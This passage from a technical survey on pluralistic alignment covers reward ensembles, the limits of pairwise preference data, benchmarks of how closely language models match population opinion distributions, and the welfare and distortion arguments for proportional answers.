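The values of α are far below what the theory allows. With ten colours and exact pairwise shares, the algorithm guarantees at least 2/10, but the trained model reached only 0.09. The other two tasks have only two kinds of answer, so exact proportions should be possible, yet α was 0.14 and 0.50. Missing information about first choices can't explain these gaps. Training is a more likely cause, since it included a KL penalty that pulls the model towards its pretrained behaviour. Kim and colleagues also point to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers in the other two tasks. They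 describe the results as initial evidence.

### Pairwise calibration

Another approach is to look for any set of rankings that fits the comparisons, without claiming that it is the true one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble of k reward functions whose weights add up to one. The ensemble's predicted share for y over y' is the total weight of the functions that give y the higher score. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

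average of (predicted share − true share)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses that the model from the supervised step writes.

An ensemble with one function for each voter would have no error, but it would be enormous, and developers don't observe any voter's complete preferences. For one prompt with n responses, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of roughly n² functions always exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find one in general, even when given the share of voters who prefer each response in every pair.

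Approximate calibration needs far fewer functions. If we draw k voters at random and use their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair with share P is P × (1 − P) / k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one set of k functions must do as well as this average. An ensemble of 25 functions is therefore enough for a mean squared error of ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, however many voters and responses there are. Halpern and colleagues state the result as an ensemble size of order 1/ε.

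They also prove that developers can leave out extreme reward functions, meaning those that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible function does. However, if the cutoff is roughly five times the best function's rate of disagreement, leaving these functions out could raise the typical error from 10 to 35 percentage points in the worst case.

#### From a dataset to the population

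In practice, an ensemble learns from a limited number of comparisons, each judged by a few annotators. If n annotators judge a pair, the observed share who prefer one option varies around the true share P with variance P × (1 − P) / n. For a 60/40 split and four annotators, this adds an average of 0.06 to even a perfect ensemble's measured squared error. This addition is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one is best, but it makes it harder to tell how close the best one is to the true shares.

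Halpern and colleagues' generalisation theorem bounds the difference between the measured error and its expected value for N comparisons. With probability 1 − q, the difference is at most

√(2D × log(eN/D) / N) + √(log(1/q) / (2N)), where D = 20(d + 1)k × log(2(d + 1)k).

Here d is the VC dimension of the reward functions, a measure of how many different patterns of comparisons they can fit. For linear reward functions, d is at most the number of features. The number of comparisons the theorem requires therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions times the number of features. With eight functions and 4,096 features, D is about 7 million, so the bound is not useful until N reaches tens of millions.

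#### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward function at a time. They fit the first to the observed shares, such as 0.75 when three of four annotators agree, rather than to the majority's choice. They fit each later function to the ensemble's remaining error, then recalculate all the weights. They trained eight reward functions from Llama 3 8B on each of four datasets.

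| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On prompts held out of training, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could achieve by predicting that everyone prefers the response it scores higher. The improvement levelled off at around six functions.

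This standard is easy to beat, because a Bradley–Terry reward model also predicts shares between 0 and 1. For the five voters, a single function that predicts unanimity has a squared error of at least 0.16 on each pair. The fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts 57 or 63 percent where the true share is 60 percent, so its squared error is about 0.001. The experiments therefore show that small ensembles can represent disagreement, but they do not show that ensembles predict it better than an ordinary reward model.

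#### Why calibrated pairs can miss first choices

At least two ensembles are perfectly calibrated for the five voters. One uses three functions, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, that rank the responses as the original group does. Another uses two functions, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, that rank them as the second group does.

Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use an ensemble, such as showing users a range of answers or letting them choose a perspective. One option is to train a separate policy for each function and draw one at random according to the weights. If each policy returns the response its function scores highest, the first ensemble gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the second gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). The second never produces the response arguing for the ban, although two of the original five voters like that response best. The second ensemble is also smaller, so anyone who prefers small ensembles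 would choose it.

Ideally, the weight of the functions that rank a response highest would match the fraction of people who do, but Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't provide that fraction. They suggest collecting rankings or asking people to choose the best of several responses.

### Asking each person more than one question

With three responses, two comparisons per person are enough to find the share of people who rank a given response first. If a developer asks each person to compare y1 with y2 and y1 with y3, the fraction who choose y1 both times is the share who rank it first. That share is 0.4 in the original group and 0 in the second. The developer only has to record that the two answers came from the same person, which is missing from standard training data.

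With four responses, two comparisons per person no longer suffice in general. Consider four voters with these rankings:

- y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y4
- y4 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2
- y4 ≻ y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3
- y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y4

The four ballots split evenly on every pair of responses. If we reverse all four, every pair is still even, and the fraction of voters who give any particular combination of answers to two comparisons also stays the same. But the first-choice shares change from (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Asking voters to choose the best of three responses doesn't distinguish the original group from the reversed one either, because whether a response is the best of three depends on only two comparisons.

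Positive results for longer lists therefore need assumptions about how one person's preferences hang together. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes several.

| Data from each person | What it identifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons | The distribution of voter types | Preferences depend on known features through a weighted sum, plus mild structural conditions |
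| A choice of the best of three | Essentially the whole distribution of preferences | A latent-utility model, plus structural conditions |
| A full ranking of the list | First-choice shares on that list | None beyond honest and consistent answers |

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) proved the result on two comparisons for voters who answer with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved it for voters who always choose the response they value more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the work of Chidambaram and colleagues as a reason to collect ternary feedback, which covers three responses instead of two. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) proved the result on choices from three responses. All these theorems depend on the model of preferences being correct, but a person's views on thousands of prompts may not reduce to a weighted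 sum of known features.

Developers don't need such a model if they collect full rankings, as some already do. The rankings from OpenAI's labellers show each labeller's favourite on the list, but OpenAI split the rankings into pairs for training, which discarded this information.

The data also don't show what a split vote means. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether people disagree because of lasting differences between them or because a forced choice hides some options. If 60 percent choose y, all of them may prefer it, or 20 percent may prefer it while the other 80 percent are indifferent and choose at random. Allowing people to answer "no preference" would separate these two cases.

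Strength of preference is harder to recover. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose every voter follows the Bradley–Terry formula and values y at 0.405 more than y'. Then y wins 60 percent of comparisons. It also wins 60 percent if 65 percent of voters value it at 2.5 more and 35 percent value it at 10 less, but then its average reward is almost 2 lower than that of y'. According to the survey, how long people take to answer can provide some information about strength of preference.

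### A few annotators for a whole population

So far, we have assumed that the whole group votes, but annotators are usually a small sample of the people whose preferences matter. If 60 percent of a population prefer y, the share in a random sample of 40 people will typically fall between 45 and 75 percent. Asking the same 40 people to judge more pairs doesn't narrow this range for any one pair.

Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats this as a statistical learning problem, in which a rule based on a finite sample of people and issues has to generalise to the rest. The generalisation theorem for pairwise calibration has the same form, and it assumes that annotators are a random sample of the population. Annotators hired through a screening test are not a random sample, and collecting more comparisons from them cannot correct for that.

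Small samples are especially a problem for population-proportional alignment because it relies on the smallest of many estimated shares. If only one person labels each pair, the smallest estimated share is 0 for any response that loses a comparison. A response that wins all its comparisons then gets all the probability. If every response loses at least once, as happens 24 percent of the time for the five voters, the smallest share is 0 for every response and the formula is undefined. A model that pools information from similar prompts can reduce this problem, but the proportions then depend on how well the model generalises.

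### An unlimited list of responses

A voter's first choice is their favourite among the responses on a list. A language model can write an unlimited number of responses, and the list contains only those the developer sampled. A larger sample may include one that the voter likes better, so even a complete set of rankings identifies first-choice shares only for the responses that were ranked.

Near-duplicates make the problem worse. If a response is duplicated exactly, the copies divide its first-choice share and the other responses keep theirs. Population-proportional alignment doesn't have this property. Suppose the developer adds a second wording of the argument for the ban, and the five voters' population splits evenly between the two wordings. Each wording still has a smallest pairwise share of 0.4, so the bounds are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The total probability of an argument for the ban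 rises from 0.29 to 0.44. With ten wordings it would be 0.8, although only 40 percent of voters like that argument best.

Reward models are also sensitive to near-duplicates. In the earlier group, y2 gets a higher reward than the majority's favourite, y1, only because everyone prefers y2 to y3. Each paraphrase of y3 increases y2's lead. The survey describes a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). It represents responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together, and weights each response by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Paraphrases therefore share their weight. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

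Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with a small penalty on large rewards, a near-duplicate of a text gets nearly the same reward as the original and barely changes the rewards of other texts. The theorem requires that the share of people who prefer one text to another change gradually as either text's representation changes. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a text, so the developer needs a representation that places the two versions far apart.

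However, duplicating an answer still changes the resulting lottery even when the rewards are stable. A softmax gives each duplicate its own share of probability, so the duplicated answer gains probability overall, as it does under preference matching. To prevent this, a developer would have to apply the weights to the lottery as well.

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties by counting kinds of answer instead of individual texts, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with friendly and unfriendly answers. But they must then choose the categories, and the proportions depend on that choice. For the five voters, the first-choice shares are 0.4 and 0.6 if the categories are "for the ban" and "everything else", but 0.8 and 0.2 if they are "takes a side" and "balanced".

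## How closely do language models follow a population's distribution?

Survey questions avoid the problem of an unlimited list of responses because they offer everyone the same few options. For many questions, the answers of a large sample of people are already public. A researcher can ask a language model the same question, measure how often it gives each answer, and compare the two distributions.

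If each respondent chooses the option they agree with most, the survey measures the share of respondents who rank each option first. Pairwise comparisons alone don't provide these shares.

### Distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. If 40 percent of a city's residents support a ban on cars in the centre, 20 percent are undecided and 40 percent oppose it, such a model would answer "yes", "undecided" and "no" in those proportions.

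Distributional pluralism is the empirical counterpart of the axioms, though its scope is narrower. It requires a model's output to match a given target distribution, but does not specify how to combine individual preferences, for example whether second choices should count.

Someone therefore has to choose whose distribution the model should follow. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the right choice is unclear for a general-purpose model, and that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people would give each answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the desired behaviour and the reference population as separate choices. Two studies that test distributional pluralism can disagree because one uses a whole country as its target and the other uses a subgroup.

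### Two distances

Suppose the five voters with views on cars in the city centre answer a survey with their first choices, so the target is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ × (sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all options y).

Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. If the population's shares for y1, y2 and y3 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a model always gives y1, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6. With only two options, the distance is the difference between the model's and the population's shares for either option.

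Total variation ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance takes it into account by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale. For options one step apart, it is

W(p, q) = sum of |P(k) − Q(k)| over k = 1, …, n − 1,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the total shares of the first k options. For the same model the cumulative shares are 1 and 1, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 for the voters, so the distance is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.

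| Model's distribution over y1, y2, y3 | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Always y1: (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Always y2: (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Softmax of the fitted reward model: (0.33, 0.43, 0.25) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Equal probabilities: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Which of the first two models is closer to the voters depends on the measure. Always giving the balanced answer y2 gets more answers wrong, but none is off by more than one step. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) accordingly uses total variation for unordered options and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

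In the last row, a model with no information about these voters comes closest to their distribution. When a population is evenly divided, a low distance may mean only that the model's distribution is flat.

Some studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, and with natural logarithms it ranges from 0 to 0.69. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

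### Reading a model's distribution

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three ways to obtain a model's distribution of answers. Researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens for the options, such as "1" and "2". They can also ask it to write a sequence of 30 sample answers in one response, or to state percentages, which is called a verbalised distribution. A fourth way is to ask the question many times and count the answers, often after telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person, called a persona.

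Token probabilities and repeated questions show how a model answers, while asking it for percentages shows how accurately it describes the population. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could describe a distribution much better than they could follow it, and called the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured how often a model's token probabilities conflict with the percentages it states. For three open models on questions from the World Values Survey, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage 37 percent of the time. A model could therefore score well on its stated percentages even if it usually gives a different answer from the one it rated most common.

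Their results also include a flat distribution that scores well. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not told to represent any country, the percentages it stated matched Mongolia's answers better than those of all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. Mongolia's answers are nearly uniform, and the stated percentages tend to be flat too. On a scale from 0 (all answers the same) to 1 (uniform), the average entropy was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

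### Early findings

*OpinionQA*, the best-known test of this kind, comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Answers from text-davinci-003, a model trained with human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, which reflected the dominant view of some groups and left out everyone else's.

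Sorensen and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training, the training on instructions and human judgments that follows pretraining on text. On a set of international survey questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire GPT-3's later version was closer to people than the earlier one. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because OpenAI no longer offered the original models.

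*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that post-trained models give a narrower distribution of answers but also write longer ones, each of which may cover several perspectives. A test that records only the chosen option doesn't detect those perspectives.

### Recent models describe populations well

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 estimated how groups of Europeans answered survey questions. On 400 randomly chosen combinations of group and question, their average total variation distance from the real answers was about 0.06. They did as well as a specialised model built for the task (0.061) and better than a statistical model based on demographics (0.068). On new questions, the two Claude models were more accurate than the specialised model, with distances of 0.033 and 0.037 compared with 0.047.

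These distances are low partly because the groups are similar to their countries. For 14 to 20 percent of the larger differences between a group and its country, the Claude models gave exactly the national figure, which suggests that their input included it. If so, they were adjusting a known distribution rather than producing one from scratch. They got the direction of the difference right about four times in five, counting an unchanged figure as half right.

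### Their samples are too narrow

Results are much worse when the model produces the answers one by one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six models 640 personas and asked for a choice on eight issues. The share choosing a given option differed from the population's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6-sol, the newest model named, was off by 31 points, no better than the much older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini at 30. With a set of American personas, 97 to 100 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers were the same on three of five questions.

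The study used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer, so all the variety came from the personas. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o personas and 100 OpinionQA questions at the ordinary temperature of 1. When they repeated each question 50 times with the same persona, 57 percent of the persona-question combinations produced the same answer every time. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey. Asking the model once for the percentages instead reduced the distance to 0.22.

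Choosing personas to match the actual respondents made no significant difference. The failure also doesn't seem to come from a lack of knowledge about the population, because even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the survey (0.34) than the sampled answers were (0.49).

Jang and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the prompt stated the target, so the test required no knowledge of public opinion. GPT-4o chose A in all 200 trials when the prompt specified choosing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It returned 42 in 78 percent of trials when prompted for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

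Raising the temperature T is the obvious remedy, because it evens out the probabilities. If the two most probable answers differ by g in log-probability at T = 1, their odds at temperature T are

exp(g / T).

For some targets, g was more than 14. At T = 2, the highest setting the provider allows, the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 would need a temperature of about 17, which would turn ordinary text into nonsense.

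Varying the prompt works somewhat better. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the question from one persona to the next, which reduced the distance on OpinionQA from 0.46 to 0.36. Another option is to have the model state the percentages and an ordinary program draw an answer from them, since programs can easily draw at random. The answers would then reproduce any errors in the model's percentages.

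### Accuracy about individuals rewards narrow predictions

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on behavioural data, including answers to a personality questionnaire. It had the models predict each person's answer, then compared the pooled predictions with the pooled human answers. Samples of people also differ from each other by chance, so the practical minimum for the Wasserstein distance here is about 0.26.

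| Model | Correct, from demographics | Distance | Correct, from the person's other answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 49.0% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 0.88 | 48.0% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 0.75 | 48.5% | 0.36 |
| Centaur-70B | 24.7% | 0.43 | 36.1% | 0.49 |

Of the four models, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted individuals best when given only a person's demographics, but it was the furthest from the group's distribution. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, showed the reverse pattern. Across nine tasks, the general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined more closely reproduced 53 to 70 percent of the standard deviation of human answers, compared with 93 percent for Centaur.

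Predicting individuals accurately conflicts with matching the group's distribution because the best guess for each person is the most likely answer. Suppose 60 percent of the people with a given description answer "yes". Predicting "yes" for all of them is right 60 percent of the time, while predicting "yes" at random with probability 0.6 is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. But the more accurate method produces a distribution of 100 to 0 instead of 60 to 40. With more information about each person, the best guesses vary more between people, and the conflict becomes smaller. In the right half of the table, the general-purpose models are close to the practical minimum.

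### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is one that has been through pretraining only. Sorensen and colleagues suggest why its distribution should be closer to a population's. Pretraining minimises the loss −log π(y) on each recorded text y. If people give the answers with frequencies P(y), the average loss is

−(sum of P(y) × log π(y)) = (entropy of P) + KL(P ‖ π),

which is smallest when π equals P. For the five voters' first choices, the loss is 1.05 at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), 1.18 at the softmax of the fitted reward model, and infinite for a model that always gives y2.

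Random dictatorship picks a person at random and adopts their first choice, so a recorded answer from a randomly chosen person is one draw from it. Training a model on such answers therefore leads it to give each answer in proportion to the share of people whose first choice it is, without any reward model. In pretraining, however, the population is whoever wrote the texts, which differs from the population of a survey.

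The evidence mostly supports this explanation. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on seven datasets. The base version had the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the average was 0.083 for base versions and 0.228 for post-trained ones. But these figures count only valid answers, and the base models put about half of their probability on text that doesn't answer the question. A base model can therefore have the right proportions among its valid answers and still often fail to answer.

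Jang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2, through every stage of training. Its average total variation distance from a set of stated targets rose at each stage.

| Stage | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers | 0.44 |

Additional training does not by itself move a model away from the targets. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, stayed as close to the targets as its base model (0.17 against 0.20), whereas the instruction-tuned version was much further away (0.54). The same effect appears in a Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF isn't necessary for it. Preference collapse under a KL penalty can therefore be only part of the explanation.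 These comparisons cover small models, because developers rarely release the base versions of their largest ones.

Whether a base or post-trained model works better also depends on the task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) favours base models for simulations that generate text, but the accurate estimates of European opinion came from post-trained models that stated percentages. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models simulate groups better and that standard post-training conflicts with reproducing diverse opinions.

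### Similar answers to open prompts

Outside surveys, researchers don't know what share of people would give each answer, so they measure how much a model's answers vary. One widely discussed claim is that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving very similar answers to open-ended prompts. The main example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into only two clusters.

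In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data and did not find the two clusters. They also object to using the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

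The evidence of narrowing is clearer on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Sorensen and colleagues set 22 tasks with many valid answers and sampled 100 answers per task. Given just a description of the task, post-trained models produced an average of only 12 different valid answers. Base models averaged 6, because most of their answers were invalid.

A model can give varied answers without being distributionally pluralistic. If it gives a hundred different answers equally often, it doesn't match a population in which most people give one of the same three answers.

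### Training for a distribution

Spectrum Tuning, a method from Sorensen and colleagues' paper of the same name, trains a model with the pretraining loss on data chosen for variety. The data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, individual tastes and random draws. Each training example contains a description of the task and then several answers in random order, often from the same person. The model learns to predict only the answers. For the first answer, it has only the description, so the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the distribution of answers. It can then adjust its predictions after each answer it sees.

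The tuned models were tested on datasets from other sources.

| Model version | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Different valid answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 6 |
| Post-trained | 0.228 | 12 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 0.069 | 37 |

Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning improved the match in 10 of 21 cases, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in one. This gain is modest, but the tuned models put over 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, which makes the proportions usable. Tuning a post-trained model instead of a base model gave the same average divergence of 0.069, so the narrowing from post-training seems to be reversible.

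On standard tests of general ability with one correct answer, the tuned models performed about as well as base models and generally worse than post-trained ones. They also often failed to follow precise instructions, such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single answer and matching a distribution may conflict so fundamentally that developers will need a separate model for each.

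Fine-tuning on behavioural data has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 650,000 examples. Predictions of distributions improved by 46 to 63 percent, compared with 4 to 12 percent for predictions about individuals. But the training and test data came from the same kinds of games and questionnaires, so the result doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new subjects.

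*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's answers with the distribution of answers in its training data. The model improves on the survey it learned from only if its distribution is closer to the test population's than the training distribution is. This check is useful for any claim that a fine-tuned model matches a population.

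*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to change a model's distribution rather than measure it. Feng and others made one such attempt in 2024, using a separate language model for each community and weighting each model by its community's share of the population. Their method resembles group preference matching, with a model in place of each subgroup's lottery. It works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

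### Opinions people hold and answers they want

The survey studies above all measure either how well a model describes a population's opinions or how closely its own answers follow them. Neither measurement shows whether the model's answers to open prompts follow what people prefer to receive, which is what preference matching concerns. Unlike survey respondents, RLHF annotators judge responses and don't report their own opinions.

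A group's distribution of opinions can differ widely from its distribution of preferred responses. Suppose two people in a group of five support a ban on cars, one is undecided and two oppose it. When asked which response they would like from a model, one supporter chooses the argument for the ban and the other four people choose the response that sets out both sides. The opinions are then (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but the preferred responses, ordered as for the ban, both sides and against, are (0.2, 0.8, 0). A model that matches one of these distributions perfectly has a total variation distance of 0.6 from the other.

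A model can therefore give a narrow distribution of answers and still reproduce a population's preferences. If four people in five want the balanced response, a model that follows first-choice shares will give it four times out of five, and will look too uniform in a test based on their opinions. A model can also match an opinion survey accurately by arguing for positions that few people want to read. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show a sample of the population several responses to the same open prompt, record each person's favourite and compare those choices with how often the model produces each kind of response.

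## Should an AI system reproduce a group's preferences?

Suppose a developer could measure what share of a population prefers each response and train a model to produce the responses in exactly those proportions. Whether the developer should do so would still be an open question.

### The case for proportional answers

The main argument for reproducing a group's preferences is fairness to minorities. Xiao and colleagues want training to preserve minority preferences. If a system gives each answer as often as voters rank it first, a group's influence on the answers equals its share of the voters.

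This matters more at scale, because a widely used model may answer the same question for a million people. If 51 percent prefer one answer, a majoritarian model gives that answer to all of them, while a proportional model gives the other answer to about 490,000. By contrast, a party that loses an election can win the next one, and readers who dislike one newspaper can buy another. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from a mixture of perspectives makes trained models less likely to reuse a few high-reward responses, which is particularly valuable in creative work.

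A lottery also avoids imposing one view, because the group's preferences determine how often each answer appears. A model that always argues for the car ban, or always sets out both sides, instead applies a single policy to everyone who asks.

Proportional answers can even maximise welfare, if we measure it in an egalitarian way. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The average is 2 in both cases, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher when everyone gets 2. Now suppose each voter values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. A voter whose favourite is y then expects a utility of p(y) from the lottery p, so maximising the product means maximising

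sum of w(y) × log p(y) over all responses y,

where w(y) is the first-choice share of y. The maximum is at p = w. By this standard proportional answers are the best possible, whereas a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0 because some people get nothing.

### What happens to a compromise

Under the Nash argument's assumption, people get nothing from any response except their favourite. Three equal groups might have a, b and c as their respective favourites and all rank a fourth response, d, second. In a vote between d and any one of the others, d would win by two groups to one, yet its first-choice share is zero.

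Suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice is worth v and anything lower is worth 0. The next table gives the average utility of three policies. The calculation for the matching lottery also assumes that each group's second choices split evenly between the other two groups' favourites.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c, d | v = 0.9 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
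| Matching lottery | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Always d | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

When the compromise is nearly as good as a favourite, choosing by first-choice shares loses almost two thirds of the available utility. The loss grows with the number of groups. With ten groups, the lottery's average utility would be 0.1, while the compromise would still give everyone 0.9.

The average utility of a lottery over responses is a weighted average of the responses' average utilities, so it can't be higher than the best response's. Someone who knows everyone's utilities and cares only about the average therefore has no reason to use a lottery. An argument for using one must be based on fairness or on not knowing the utilities.

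Proportional shares aren't always fairest either. At v = 0.9, Nash welfare is highest when the model always produces d, because everyone then gets 0.9 instead of 1/3. The same change happens with the five voters if each values their second choice at v and their last choice at 0. At v = 0, Nash welfare is highest when the model produces the answers in their first-choice shares (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Once v reaches about 0.44, it is highest when the model always produces the balanced answer, y2. The right policy therefore depends on v, which rankings don't include.

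### How much welfare can each method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the highest possible average utility even in the worst case, and a distortion of 3 means it may achieve only a third of it.

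Random dictatorship has a distortion of at most m − 1 if there are m responses, at least three, and every voter values their favourite at 1 and the rest between 0 and 1. The best response then has an average utility of at most 1. Voters whose favourite is y get it with probability w(y), so the lottery's average utility is at least the sum of w(y)² over all responses. If the best response is nobody's favourite, the first choices fall on at most m − 1 responses, and this sum is at least 1/(m − 1). If it is somebody's favourite, the lottery sometimes produces it, and the ratio of the two averages is still at most m − 1. In the compromise example, the bound is 3, and the actual ratio at v = 0.9 is 2.7.

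According to Gölz and colleagues, the distortion of any rule based on exact rankings must grow at least in proportion to √m, even if the rule can randomise and the utilities are normalised. Random dictatorship's distortion can therefore be far above this minimum when there are many responses. But random dictatorship limits the loss, whereas a maximal lottery does not. If v = 0 in the compromise example, a maximal lottery still always produces d, whose average utility is then 0, while random dictatorship achieves 1/3.

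Noisy choices change this comparison. Gölz and colleagues assume that each voter has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability

σ(η × (u(y) − u(y'))),

where η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Someone who is nearly indifferent then chooses almost at random, so comparisons reveal something about the strength of preferences. The bounds depend on

D = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

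which is close to η/2 when η is large. At η = 5, a voter chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 with probability 0.993, and D is 2.53.

| Method | Distortion | At η = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per voter and many responses | at least D | at least 2.53 |
| NLHF, with or without a limit on KL divergence | at most D | at most 2.53 |
| RLHF without such a limit | more than D, at most D² | 2.53 to 6.42 |
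| RLHF with such a limit | can grow exponentially with η | – |

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a single prompt and the same η for everyone. They also compare each method with the best single lottery for the whole population.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η = 5, and about 9 percent of voters value response x at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91 percent value x at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses x, and the majority rejects it only 55 percent of the time. Across all voters, each response in any pair is chosen half the time, so one comparison per voter can't distinguish x from the other responses. But x has an average utility of 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others.

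NLHF reaches the bound because no other permitted policy beats it. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η × (u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η × (u/4 − ℓ × v), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η.

Let u be the utility of a response from the NLHF policy and v the utility of a response from the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side averages at least 0, and so the right side does too. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the NLHF policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D.

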